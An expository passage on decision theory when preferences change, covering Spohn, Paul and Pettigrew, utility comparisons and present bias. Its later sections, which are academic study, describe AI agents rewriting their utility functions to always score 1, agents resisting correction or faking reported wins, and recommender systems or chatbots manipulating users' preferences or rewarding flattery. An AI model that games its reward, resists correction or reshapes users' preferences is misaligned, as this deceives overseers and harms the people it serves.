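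The traveller is right to violate the reflection principle. Nobody should defer to beliefs that she expects to get from forgetting, drugs or brainwashing. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023), Spohn adds a second principle for these cases, which runs backwards:

P₁(A given that P₀(A) = x) = x

If the traveller wakes up sure of 11 and finds a note saying that last night he thought both times equally likely, he should go back to giving each a probability of 0.5. The two principles can't both apply to the same change of belief, since the agent in each state would have to defer to the other state. On Spohn's account, the agent should defer to whichever of her two states she judges to be better placed.

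### A holiday brochure and a street market

The second pair of stories is harder to explain away, because only tastes change. Late one evening, after the travel agency has closed, someone reads a beautiful brochure and wants to book a €3,000 holiday. She can decide now to go to the agency first thing in the morning and allow herself no more doubts, or she can sleep on it and see whether she is still excited.

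In the other story, she is about to walk down a street where hawkers sell cheap ornaments. They ask €20 and might come down to €5, but she doesn't think the ornaments are worth even that. She can ignore the hawkers or listen to them. If she listens, they may talk her into wanting one.

In both stories, what she now prefers has utility 1 for her and the alternative has 0. If she protects her preference, she will act on it. If she exposes it to change, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will reverse, and she will then choose the alternative. By her present utilities, protecting it is worth 1 and exposing it is worth

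0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

If the probability of a reversal is p, exposing her preference is worth 1 − p, which is at most 1. Joint probabilities don't help this time, because she isn't uncertain about anything the change would reveal.

Spohn doesn't think either story has an objectively correct answer. But many people would distrust the brochure's effect on them and sleep on it, and the same people might well decide to ignore the hawkers. A rule that uses only the tree can't recommend both.

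Consulting the later selves doesn't help either. By the utilities she will have when she chooses, she gets 1 whatever happens, so protecting and exposing her preference come out level. One could also mix the two standards. In the model of *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences* (2026), each self chooses the outlook of the next self. It judges the future partly by its own utilities, with weight λ, and partly by those of the selves who will live through it, with weight 1 − λ. Applied to the holiday, this makes sleeping on it worth

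λ × 0.5 + (1 − λ) × 1 = 1 − 0.5λ

Committing herself tonight is still worth 1, so waiting is not better for any positive λ, and at λ = 0 the two options tie.

### Better and worse states for deciding

Spohn suggests that the tree leaves out whether the agent regards a later state of mind as *superior* or *inferior* to her present one for making the decision. Most people think they decide better after learning something and worse when forgetful, drunk or in emotional turmoil. But the judgement is the agent's own, so someone who has learned to trust her rare moments of excitement may think she will be in a worse state in the morning and commit herself tonight.

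In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn turns this idea into a decision rule. The agent first predicts what she will choose in each later state, as a sophisticated agent does. She then evaluates that choice from the best state for deciding that she could have reached. This is the state she would be in if she had undergone every change she regards as an improvement and none she regards as a deterioration.

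He gives the example of a dinner party in the countryside, where he expects to get drunk. If he goes by car, he will want to drive home, because by then driving will seem worth −5 and a taxi −30. While sober, he values driving home drunk at −50. Taking a taxi both ways is worth −40. He regards the drunken state as inferior, so he uses the sober value of −50 and orders a taxi for both ways.

The new rule is needed for the brochure example but not for the dinner party, where Strotz's sophisticated agent also judges by her present attitudes and would order the taxi too. Suppose the traveller with the brochure thinks she will be better placed to decide in the morning. If she sleeps on it, she will choose whatever she then prefers, which is worth 1 by the standards of the morning. If she commits herself tonight, she will book the holiday. That choice is also judged by the better states she could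 have reached in the morning, and in half of them she wouldn't want to go, so committing herself is worth only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

But if she listens to the hawkers and they win her over, she will be in a worse state to decide. She therefore uses her present utilities, which are 1 for ignoring the hawkers and 0.5 for listening to them. The same tree now leads to opposite choices in the two stories, as it should. The calculation assumes that the utilities of different selves are on a common scale, an assumption Spohn accepts but doesn't defend.

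### Putting the judgement into the tree

One could try to save the tree by adding a reward for being a certain sort of agent, which Cadilhac and colleagues think Spohn's trees lack. In both stories, they say, the person may want not to be impulsive. This preference is about the kind of agent she is when she chooses, not about where she ends up. They represent it in a network that shows which preferences depend on which others. Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, gives axioms for a related idea, that an evaluator values a choice both for its outcome and for the preferences it reveals.

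However, if the reward for not acting on impulse is fixed, then oddly, the more the brochure tempts her, the less reason she has to wait. Suppose the reward is 0.6. Sleeping on the holiday is then worth 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, which is more than the 1 she gets from committing herself tonight. But if a more tempting brochure leads her to give the holiday a utility of 3 tonight, committing herself is worth 3, while sleeping on it is worth only 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1.

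Spohn rejects such bonuses because he doesn't want the agent to trade a better point of view for other benefits. If being a doubting intellectual only added a bonus, a sufficiently happy idiot would be better off. A bonus also counts only if the agent reaches the superior state, and the traveller who commits herself tonight never reaches the state from which she should judge that choice. His rule does allow her to enter an inferior state. She might accept a painkiller that clouds her judgement, provided she approves of the exchange while her head is clear.

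A more promising approach is to treat her as uncertain about what the holiday is worth to her. Suppose it is worth 2 if she will still be keen in the morning and −1 if she won't, while staying at home is worth 0. Committing now is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, whereas deciding in the morning is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. An ornament, by contrast, might be worth −1 whatever the hawkers make her feel, so listening to them can only do harm. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) develops a general theory of such cases and proves a counterpart of Good's theorem for an agent who can refine her values before acting.

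This gives the sensible answer in both stories, but the −1 for the holiday already includes the judgement that Spohn says is missing. That value is right only if her lack of interest the next morning reflects what the holiday is worth. If she thinks that mornings merely make her dull, she should write 2 in both cases, which makes committing herself worth 2 and sleeping on it worth 1. In terms of the reflection principle, she defers to tomorrow's tastes about the holiday but not to the tastes that the hawkers might give her.

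Spohn concedes that a more detailed tree could plausibly separate either pair of stories. He replies that someone could then construct subtler pairs, which would need a still more detailed tree, and that it is hard to tell whether adding detail would always work. But a modeller who lets utilities depend on the whole path to an outcome can fit any choice she thinks reasonable, including choices in any new pair of stories. She must, however, decide which states of mind to trust before she can assign those utilities. Spohn is therefore right that a decision rule needs this judgement, but his stories don't show that a tree can't incorporate it.

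### Later versions of the rule

Spohn has kept the idea of a missing judgement and tried to build it into the theory. *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, a research proposal, adds *decision nodes* to the tree for the states of mind in which the agent might later decide. Ordinary trees show only the actions she might take at those points. *Reflective choice* (Spohn 2025) presents the resulting rule as an alternative to sophisticated choice. The rule uses the agent's own assessment of how favourable each change in her beliefs or utilities would be.

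Such a theory is hard for an agent to apply. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn calculates that a problem with only four times of action and two possible states after each choice can involve 56 nested decision situations. He doubts that anyone has ever thought through a decision in this way. He defends the general rule because it covers many simpler cases, such as putting on glasses, fighting forgetfulness and avoiding addiction.

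It is less clear what the agent should do if her judgement of which state is better also changes. The hawkers might persuade the traveller that people who refuse to haggle are too timid to see what things are worth. She would then want an ornament and also think she was now better placed to decide. In his work on belief, Spohn assumes that these judgements stay the same throughout the problem. This assumption could fail before she begins to plan, if reading the brochure convinces her that excited people make the best decisions.

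## Which preferences should judge a choice that will change them?

A hawker may give someone a taste for ornaments that fades within a week, but becoming a parent can change what she wants for the rest of her life. Pettigrew describes a person deciding whether to adopt a child. She has a close group of friends and helps run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and she prefers this life to life as a parent. But she knows that if she adopted, she would come to love the child and prefer raising it to what she does now.

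The social media user wants the same thing at 1:31 as at 1:00, which may seem a reason to discount what she wants in between. That reason doesn't apply to the adopter, because her preferences won't change back. She may also have little idea how much she would value being a parent, which is a problem even if she knows which preferences to use.

### Paul's argument

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can make such a choice rationally in the usual way. She calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if it teaches someone what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way, as with a first taste of durian. An experience is *personally transformative* if it changes the person's core preferences. A *transformative experience* is both, as having a first child often is.

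1. To choose rationally, a person must work out the expected utility of each option from the utilities of its outcomes.
2. The utility of becoming a parent depends largely on what living as a parent would be like for her.
3. She can't find out what it would be like, even approximately, until she is a parent.
4. So she can't assign a utility to becoming a parent before she decides.
5. So she can't tell which option has the higher expected utility, and can't choose rationally.

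Because of its first premise, the argument is a problem only for those who use utilities to justify preferences, as Pettigrew notes in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*. If utilities merely represent a prospective parent's preferences, those preferences need only be consistent, however little she knows about parenthood.

Paul thinks the person can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. But Paul also holds that an authentic choice requires imagining what the outcomes would be like. Someone who adopts a child for the sake of discovery hasn't done this, so her choice seems inauthentic by Paul's own standard.

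Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reject the step from the third premise to the fourth. They distinguish what an experience is like from how good it is, and think we can learn the second from other people's testimony without learning the first. I can't learn the taste of durian from a friend, but if we usually like the same foods, her disgust is good evidence that I would hate it. Similarly, Geißler and Laude (2016) put the share of parents who regret having children at about a fifth, so someone with no reason to think herself unusual can expect not to regret it. Paul objects that such averages are too coarse to show how a particular person will find parenthood. That is a reason to be uncertain about the utility of becoming a parent, but expected utility theory was designed for uncertainty. Her objection that relying on testimony is inauthentic may be right, but authenticity is a different ideal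 from rationality.

Other critics deny the second premise. Someone may want a child because her partner does, regardless of what parenthood feels like. Reuter and Messerli (2018) model this by giving each consideration a weight and scoring how strongly it favours each option.

| Consideration | Weight | For having a child | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her partner wants a child | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Her finances | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
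| What being a parent is like | 0.25 | ? | ? |

Without the last row, having a child scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, the score for not having one would rise only to 0.425. So she can rank the options without knowing what parenthood is like. This works only if the known considerations favour one option by more than the weight of the unknown one. If her partner's wishes had a weight of 0.2 and her finances 0.55, the ranking would depend on the last row.

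Reuter and Messerli asked people for their weights and found that many could form a ranking this way. Paul's main objection is that an unknown experience might be wonderful or terrible enough to outweigh everything else. The model rules this out by assuming that no consideration can score more than 1. Chituc, Paul and Crockett add that people tend to give less weight to whatever they can't evaluate, so the survey may have measured people's ignorance of parenthood instead of how much the experience matters to them.

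A third reply uses evidence about *affective forecasting*, which is predicting how happy an event will make you. Mathony and Messerli compared results for different kinds of event and found that people mispredict their happiness about as often for transformative experiences as for others. This counts against treating parenthood as a special case, but it may only mean that people also predict ordinary events badly. Paul could also object that someone might correctly forecast her level of happiness and still not know what the experience is like.

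### Putting the utility into the outcome

Pettigrew's reply is to treat a person's utility for parenthood as one more thing she is uncertain about. She divides "I become a parent" into finer outcomes, such as "I become a parent and it is worth 4 to me". That outcome is worth 4 whether or not she can imagine it. The expected utility of an act is then

EU(act) = Σ P(s and my utility function is u) × u(act and s)

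where the sum runs over all combinations of a state s and a utility function u that she might have.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and 40 per cent of parents who were once like her value parenthood at 2 while the other 60 per cent value it at 4. If she uses these figures as her probabilities, the expected value of parenthood is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. If remaining childless is worth 3, she should have the child.

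The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs (2020) objects that we can't average different people's utilities in this way. Each utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit, so one parent's 4 may not mean the same as another's. If the second group's units were half the size of hers, their 4 would be 2 on her scale, the average would fall to 2, and she should stay childless. She could avoid comparing herself with other people by relying on her own guesses about what parenthood might be worth to her, but she would still have to put the utilities of the parent she might become on the same scale as her present ones.

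### Present preferences

Now suppose Anne knows exactly how her preferences would change. She and John have long dreamed of starting a family. She would now rather go on travelling, but she expects that if they had a baby, she would prefer being settled.

Isaacs thinks the answer is easy. Anne should maximise expected utility using her current probabilities and utilities, so she should travel. If her later self would want the opposite of what she wants now, she should prevent that self from getting it. One argument for this is that rationality concerns taking the means to one's ends, and Anne doesn't yet have the ends of a settled mother.

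Pettigrew's blog post describes three cases against which one can test this answer.

- A woman loves Disney water parks. For £100 she can join a 20-year waiting list for a new one, but she knows that by then she will no longer care for them. Pettigrew thinks she shouldn't join.
- A liberal expects to drift to the right, and can choose now the immigration policy that her country will have in 20 years. He thinks she should choose a liberal one.
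- A woman has a new friend and can accept a dream job abroad that starts in 20 years. She now prefers 20 years of friendship followed by the job, but in 20 years she will prefer to stay with her friend. Here Pettigrew is unsure.

Present preferences give the right answer about immigration. They also give the right answer about the water park if the woman now wants to enjoy her holidays, since she can see that she won't enjoy this one. Likewise, someone who expects to want to retire and go fishing may already want to save for it. The friendship case is harder because the woman's later preference isn't about momentary enjoyment, and she has no reason now to regard it as a mistake.

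*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* proposes to treat the cases differently by dividing utility into three parts. The present utility of an outcome x is

U(x) = O(x) + Σ Dₜ(x) + Σ Mₜ(x)

where the sums run over present and future times. O is how objectively good she now thinks the outcome is. Dₜ is how much, at time t, she values having a life that includes certain things, whether or not they are happening at t. Mₜ is the value to her of what she is experiencing at t. Only M matters for the water park and only O for immigration.

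In the friendship case, both D and how long she holds each preference matter. Suppose that in each of the first 20 years she values the life with the job 1 unit more than the life with the lifelong friendship, and in each later year she values the life with the friendship 3 units more. If she lives for 20 years after the change, the totals are 20 for the job and 60 for the friendship, so she should refuse the job. If she lives for only five, the totals are 20 and 15, so she should take it.

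Applied to moral views, the formula also implies that an illiberal person who expects to become liberal should lock in an illiberal policy now, which not everyone will like. She has a reason to leave the decision open only if she thinks her later self will be better placed to judge, and Spohn says a decision tree lacks this information.

### Preferences about preferences

Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) suggests that Anne should ask which preferences she would prefer to have. If Anne would like to become someone who prefers settling down, she should have the child, even though she now prefers to travel. Harry Frankfurt had used such *higher-order preferences* to describe a drug addict who wants the drug but wishes he didn't.

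This seems right for Frankfurt's addict, whose wish to be free of the craving may outlast the craving. But as Pettigrew points out, higher-order preferences often change along with the others. The person who now likes being devoted to her friends and her club would, as a parent, like being devoted to her child. She would then face the same problem in choosing between her present and future higher-order preferences.

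It is also unclear why higher-order preferences should have more authority. If Anne wants to travel but wishes she wanted a family, she could resolve the conflict by giving up the wish. People are not always better off when they satisfy preferences they approve of. Luhmann and colleagues (2012) found that parents' satisfaction with life falls on average after a birth and stays below its earlier level for several years. Some of these parents had presumably wanted to want children.

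### A weighted average of selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew himself treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group. On his view, Anne should decide using a weighted average of her selves' utilities. Suppose the weights and utilities are these.

| Self | Weight | Settling down | Travelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Present | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
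| Future | 0.3 | 2 | 1 |

Settling down: 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4

Travelling: 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.6

So she should travel. With these utilities, settling down is worth 2 − w and travelling is worth 1 + w, where w is the weight given to her present self. She should travel whenever w is more than 0.5.

Strong feelings in one possible future can reverse the result. Suppose Anne might become either of two mothers, each given half of the future weight, and one values settling down at 2 and the other at 5. Settling down is then worth 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 = 1.85, which is more than 1.6.

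However, both calculations use the mother's utilities to evaluate travelling too, even though that mother will never exist if Anne never has the child. In the adoption case, Pettigrew evaluates adopting by the utilities of the future selves who would exist if the person adopted. If we apply the same rule to travelling, and Anne's taste for it would last as long as she stays childless, travelling is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.9, which is higher than even 1.85.

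Pettigrew thinks rationality alone puts few limits on the weights, so he appeals to broader ideas of what is reasonable. Anne owes her past self something if she now benefits from sacrifices it made, such as saving money for a family. Following Derek Parfit, he also lets her give less weight to a future self who will share fewer of her memories and beliefs. She may give more weight to selves whose values are close to hers. Someone who despises people who care about money would feel alienated if she studied business to please a future self who cares about it.

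These reasons are plausible, but they make the weights hard to settle, and some of them are moral. It would be odd if Anne couldn't choose rationally until she had worked out her obligations to her younger self. She also may not remember how much her younger self valued things. She could average over several pasts that fit her memories, but only the effort she actually made seems to create an obligation.

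Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that weights that favour the present can also cause dynamic inconsistency. Suppose Anne plans to travel for ten years, because travelling scores 1.6 and settling down 1.4, but after five years she comes to want a family anyway. Her present self, who wants to settle, now gets a weight of 0.6, a past self who wanted to travel gets 0.1, and her future selves, who want to settle, get 0.3. Settling down is now worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.9, and travelling 1.1, so she abandons the plan. She could prevent this by giving each self a permanent weight, much as the value Strotz placed on champagne on his birthday didn't change as the day approached. But then the weights couldn't reflect how closely each self is connected to the present one, which changes with time.

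### Can Anne compare her selves' utilities?

The average also assumes that a utility of 2 means the same for each self, which expected utility theory gives no reason to think. If we multiply future Anne's utilities by 10, they represent exactly the same preferences, but settling down is now worth 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.8 and travelling 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.3. So she should have the child, though nothing about her or her future self has changed.

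Where zero is set on a utility scale can also matter. If the same future self evaluates both lives, adding a constant to her utilities raises both totals equally. But if a mother evaluates one life and a traveller the other, adding 2 to the mother's utilities raises the total for settling down from 1.4 to 2, which is higher than the traveller's 1.9.

Anne could try to set a common scale using something she expects to value equally throughout, such as relief from a toothache. This assumes that her desire for relief will stay equally strong while her other preferences change, and her choices can't show that. Memory might help if she could recall exactly how much she used to value things, but people remember this badly. Isaacs's answer has the advantage of needing no common scale, so long as Anne's present utility function already includes her concern for her future selves. She may still find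 it hard to decide how much their satisfaction matters to her.

### Agents that can rewrite their utility functions

A program that can edit its own code might change its utility function directly. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent that, with each action, both does something in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. The utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and utility k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is below 1. They compare three ways such an agent could value the future.

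- A *hedonistic* agent evaluates each later step by the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent evaluates everything by its present utility function, and predicts its later actions as if changing that function would not affect them.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how a changed function would change its actions.

Their example is a program that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that good play earns an average of 0.6 per move, careless play earns 0.1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Counting from the next move, good play is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and careless play is worth 1.

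| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every step. Everitt and colleagues prove that always doing this is optimal for it, since 1 is the highest possible utility. It then has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it might care only about surviving to keep its perfect score. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win after the change, so it keeps its utility function.

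In the terms used for human choosers, the ignorant agent is naive and the realistic agent is sophisticated. The realistic agent follows Isaacs's rule, while the hedonistic agent judges its choices by its future preferences.

Under the main theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimally by its original utility function, whatever it observes. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster. Hibbard had reached a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent never changes its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues don't need that restriction, because their theorem covers every optimal policy, however the agent breaks ties. But they assume that the agent knows what each modification would do. Their result also doesn't rule out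 the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

A realistic agent will resist correction even if its original utility function is wrong. If it learns its values by letting its utility function change, it will want to stop learning. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) looks for goals that give an agent no incentive to prevent an update, and also defines when a goal gives the agent an incentive to change the goal itself. The test for this second incentive caps the value of any future with a changed goal at what that future would be worth with the goal preserved. If the cap changes which actions are best, the agent had a reason to tamper with its goal.

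Even an agent that accepts correction may become unable to learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that changes which improve an agent's expected performance can damage its ability to learn from later feedback. An agent might therefore make itself hard to correct without changing its goal.

These agents all evaluate a replacement utility function using one they already have, whereas Anne may have no settled preference between two lives and may form one by thinking about them. According to *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), no known technology allowed AI agents to change their objectives in the way people change their desires. An agent could pick an option at random, but this would not give it a preference between the options.

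### When someone else causes the change

One test from the literature on *nudges*, which steer people's choices without removing options, uses the later self's preferences. By this test, a nudge is acceptable if the person is glad of it afterwards, once she knows how it worked. Pettigrew describes a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone adopt a child. She comes to love the child so much that she is glad the government did it. The nudge passes the test even though it hardly respected her autonomy.

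Carroll and colleagues study the same danger in AI systems that serve people whose preferences can change. They start from a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential choice in which each action leads, with some probability, to a new state and earns a reward. In their *dynamic reward* version, the person also has a cognitive state θ, and the system's action a can affect it. Two components do most of the work:

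T(s′, θ′ given s, θ, a)

R_θ(s, a, s′)

The transition function gives the probability of moving to a new state of the world s′ and a new cognitive state θ′. The reward function for cognitive state θ gives the reward for that step as the person would assess it in that state, so the same step can have different rewards in different cognitive states. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by every reward function the person might come to have.

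In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, doing nothing is worth 10 to Bob and seeing the theories is worth −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, for whom seeing them is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state. Over three steps, doing nothing gives a total of 30. Showing him the theories every time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, if each step is scored by his preferences at the time. A system that maximises this total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

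Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such a system could have.

| Objective | Reward function used | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one the person has at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final | The one the person has at the end | Converts Bob even in a single step |
| Initial | The one the person has at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Preserves the faults of the natural course |
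| Constrained real-time | The real-time one, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The present one, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person might have | Often allows only inaction |

The initial objective applies Isaacs's rule to the person's preferences at the start. A system with this objective can have an incentive to change those preferences, as a case adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but if he became one, he would hate it and want to stop. A system that maximises his initial reward will make him a poet and keep him one even when he wants to stop.

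ParetoUD accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person might have. Among these policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without getting worse under another. This extends a stricter test that Pettigrew proposed in 2022, under which a person must approve of a nudge both before and after it. An advantage of the rule is that it never compares the size of one self's reward with another's. But natural Bob objects to the conspiracy theories and Derek would object to being a poet, so the system does nothing in both cases.

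The real-time objective does need such comparisons, but adjusting the numbers would not settle the result for Bob. If natural Bob objects to spending years as a conspiracy theorist, perhaps his −100 should be more negative when more steps remain. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own numbers in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result about the real-time objective. Suppose there are only two reward functions, the system's actions have deterministic effects, and a switch to the second function is permanent. If the average reward per step can be higher after the switch than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy will cause the switch, because the higher average eventually makes up for any initial loss of reward, however large.

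Shortening the period doesn't always help. Clickbait pleases users at once and disillusions them later, so it can be optimal only for a system that doesn't look far ahead. The theorem applies to a class of problems, while the examples with Bob and Derek show only that each objective can go wrong in some cases, not how often this would happen with real people.

Some existing systems have similar objectives. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time come close to the real-time objective. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their answers come closer to the final objective, since people rate an answer after reading it, and this may reward flattery.

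The eight objectives can't be ranked from the mathematics alone. Carroll and colleagues describe an AI trainer that can nudge Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she is energised she is glad of it and wants more. Her problem has the same states, rewards and probabilities as Bob's, yet many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let the system convert Bob. An objective that uses only the states, rewards and probabilities gives the same result in both cases, so it can't match both judgments.

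Later work has mostly widened the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if we define alignment as satisfying the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that wins approval by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers a population instead of one user, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, social networks and differences between people. Neither paper gives a rule for choosing between Bob's two sets of preferences.

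*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a difficulty that comes before choosing which preferences to judge by. Systems often learn people's moral preferences from answers collected at one time, and may then fail to predict those people's later decisions. Repeated observations can show that someone's answers to the same moral question have changed, but she may have changed her mind or may never have had a firm view.

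## Can a model contain an agent that is wrong about its own preferences?

The university applicant who believed that a place was worth 20 to her had a definite but false view of her own utilities, unlike someone who gives different answers to the same moral question and may not know what she thinks. A modeller can describe a person like the applicant by giving her two utility functions. One determines what she chooses, and she uses the other to plan, to predict her later choices, or to explain her earlier ones.

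The two functions can differ because she hasn't tried an option yet, misjudges how her tastes will change, or misreads the motives behind her past actions.

### Learning one's tastes by trying things

In 1975, Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of *adaptive utility*, in which an agent is uncertain about her own utility function. She assigns a probability to each function she might have and updates these probabilities from experience, as she would update her beliefs about the weather.

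Suppose lunch at her usual café is always worth 2 to her. Lunch at a new restaurant will always be worth 6 if she likes the food and −4 if she doesn't. She thinks the two equally likely, and one visit will settle the matter. If she has only one lunch left in town, the new restaurant is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, so she should go to the café. If she has two, she can try the new restaurant first and go back only if she likes it. This is worth

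1 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 5

Two lunches at the café are worth 4 units, so she should try the new place. She gives up 1 unit on the first day to learn something that will be worth 2 units on the second.

Pettigrew used the same device for the woman who doesn't know how much she would value being a parent. The diner's problem is easier because she can return to her café.

The diner is uncertain about her tastes, but she isn't yet mistaken about them, since she knows that she doesn't know. If she misjudges the odds, however, she may never find out. Let p be her probability of liking the new food and n the number of lunches she has left. Trying it is worthwhile only if

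p > 6/(4n + 6)

With two lunches left, p must be above 3/7, or about 0.43. Someone who puts it at 0.4 will stay with the café, even if she would have loved the new restaurant. Her unfounded pessimism can therefore last, because she doesn't eat the meal that would correct it. If she were unduly optimistic instead, she would try the restaurant and learn of her mistake after one lunch.

Trying something once can also mislead people about their own preferences. *Misinterpreting Yourself* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2025) cites an experiment by Haggag and colleagues, who made some people thirsty before they tried a new drink. These people wanted the drink more later, apparently because they mistook the effect of their thirst for a lasting liking for it.

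People who don't know what they will want have a reason to keep their options open. In 1979, David Kreps gave conditions under which a ranking of menus expresses such a *preference for flexibility*. Adding options must never make a menu worse. And if adding certain options to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu must bring none either. An agent whose ranking meets these conditions values a menu A as if she had a list of tastes that she might turn out to have:

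V(A) = Σ max U(x, s)

The sum runs over the possible tastes s, and for each one she picks the best option x in menu A. Suppose she is equally likely to be in the mood for soup or for salad, and that each is worth 4 if she is in the mood for it and 1 if she isn't. A menu with only one of them is worth 2.5, and a menu with both is worth 4. Kreps's conditions, however, exclude the dieter who prefers a menu without biscuits to the same menu with biscuits added.

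Her choice of menu doesn't show whether she is right about her future tastes. Suppose she thought she would want soup with probability 0.8, in which case soup would be worth 2.5 and salad 0.625. With probability 0.2 she would want salad, in which case salad would be worth 10 and soup 2.5. Each utility multiplied by its probability is the same as before, so she ranks every menu the same way. If she then wants soup half the time, an observer who has seen only her choices between menus can't tell whether she expected to.

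### Mispredicting a change of taste

Most people are probably neither fully naive nor fully sophisticated about how their preferences will change. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin call this *partial naivety*. A present-biased agent gives all later utility the extra weight β, but she predicts that her later selves will give it the weight β̂. She is sophisticated if β̂ = β and fully naive if β̂ = 1. If β̂ lies between β and 1, she knows that she will be tempted but underestimates how much.

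For the social media user, staying online at 1:05 was worth 8 − 10β, which is 2 at her true β of 0.6. If she believes that β is 0.7, she predicts a value of 1. She still expects that she would stay on once online, so she keeps off the site, just as a sophisticated agent would. If she believes that β is 0.9, she predicts a value of −1, so she logs on expecting to leave after five minutes but stays for thirty.

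A much smaller mistake can be harmful when someone can put a task off repeatedly. Suppose a chore takes 10 units of effort if she does it today, and each day of delay adds 1. Let β be 0.8 and δ be 1. Today, the effort of doing the chore tomorrow feels like 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 units, doing it in two days feels like 9.6, and doing it in three days feels like 10.4. She would therefore rather wait one or two days than do it now, but not three. If she knows this about herself, she will do the chore within two days.

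Now suppose she believes that β is 0.84. A two-day wait would then come to 0.84 × 12 = 10.08, so she expects her later selves to accept only one day's delay. She concludes that she will do the chore by the day after tomorrow at the latest, which is soon enough that she leaves it today. She reasons the same way every day and never does it.

This result depends on every day being alike. *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2021) models borrowers who can repeatedly put off repaying a loan and for whom the difficulty of repaying varies unpredictably. With enough variation, even naive borrowers repay when it is easy, and a small error about β does only a little harm.

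Tastes also change for reasons other than the passing of time. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. They call this *projection bias*. Let u(c, s) be the utility of consuming c in state s, which might be hunger, addiction or a mood. Someone now in state s′ predicts that in state s her utility will be

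(1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

If α is 0 she predicts correctly, and if α is 1 she expects her present tastes to last.

For the made-up smoker, a cigarette was worth 1 unit of other goods when she had never smoked and 4 once she had built up a stock of past use. If α is 0.5, she predicts as a beginner that a cigarette will be worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. She therefore expects to quit as soon as smoking has a drawback worth 3 units to her, such as a new flatmate who hates it. By the time the flatmate moves in, a cigarette is worth 4, so she goes on smoking. Becker and Murphy's addict has the same utility function but would have foreseen this.

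Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some would receive it just after lunch, and others late in the afternoon, when they would be hungry. The workers also made the choice at one of these two times. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as crisps or a chocolate bar.

| | For a time when they would be hungry | For a time when they would be full |
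|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78 | 42 |
| Chose while full | 56 | 26 |

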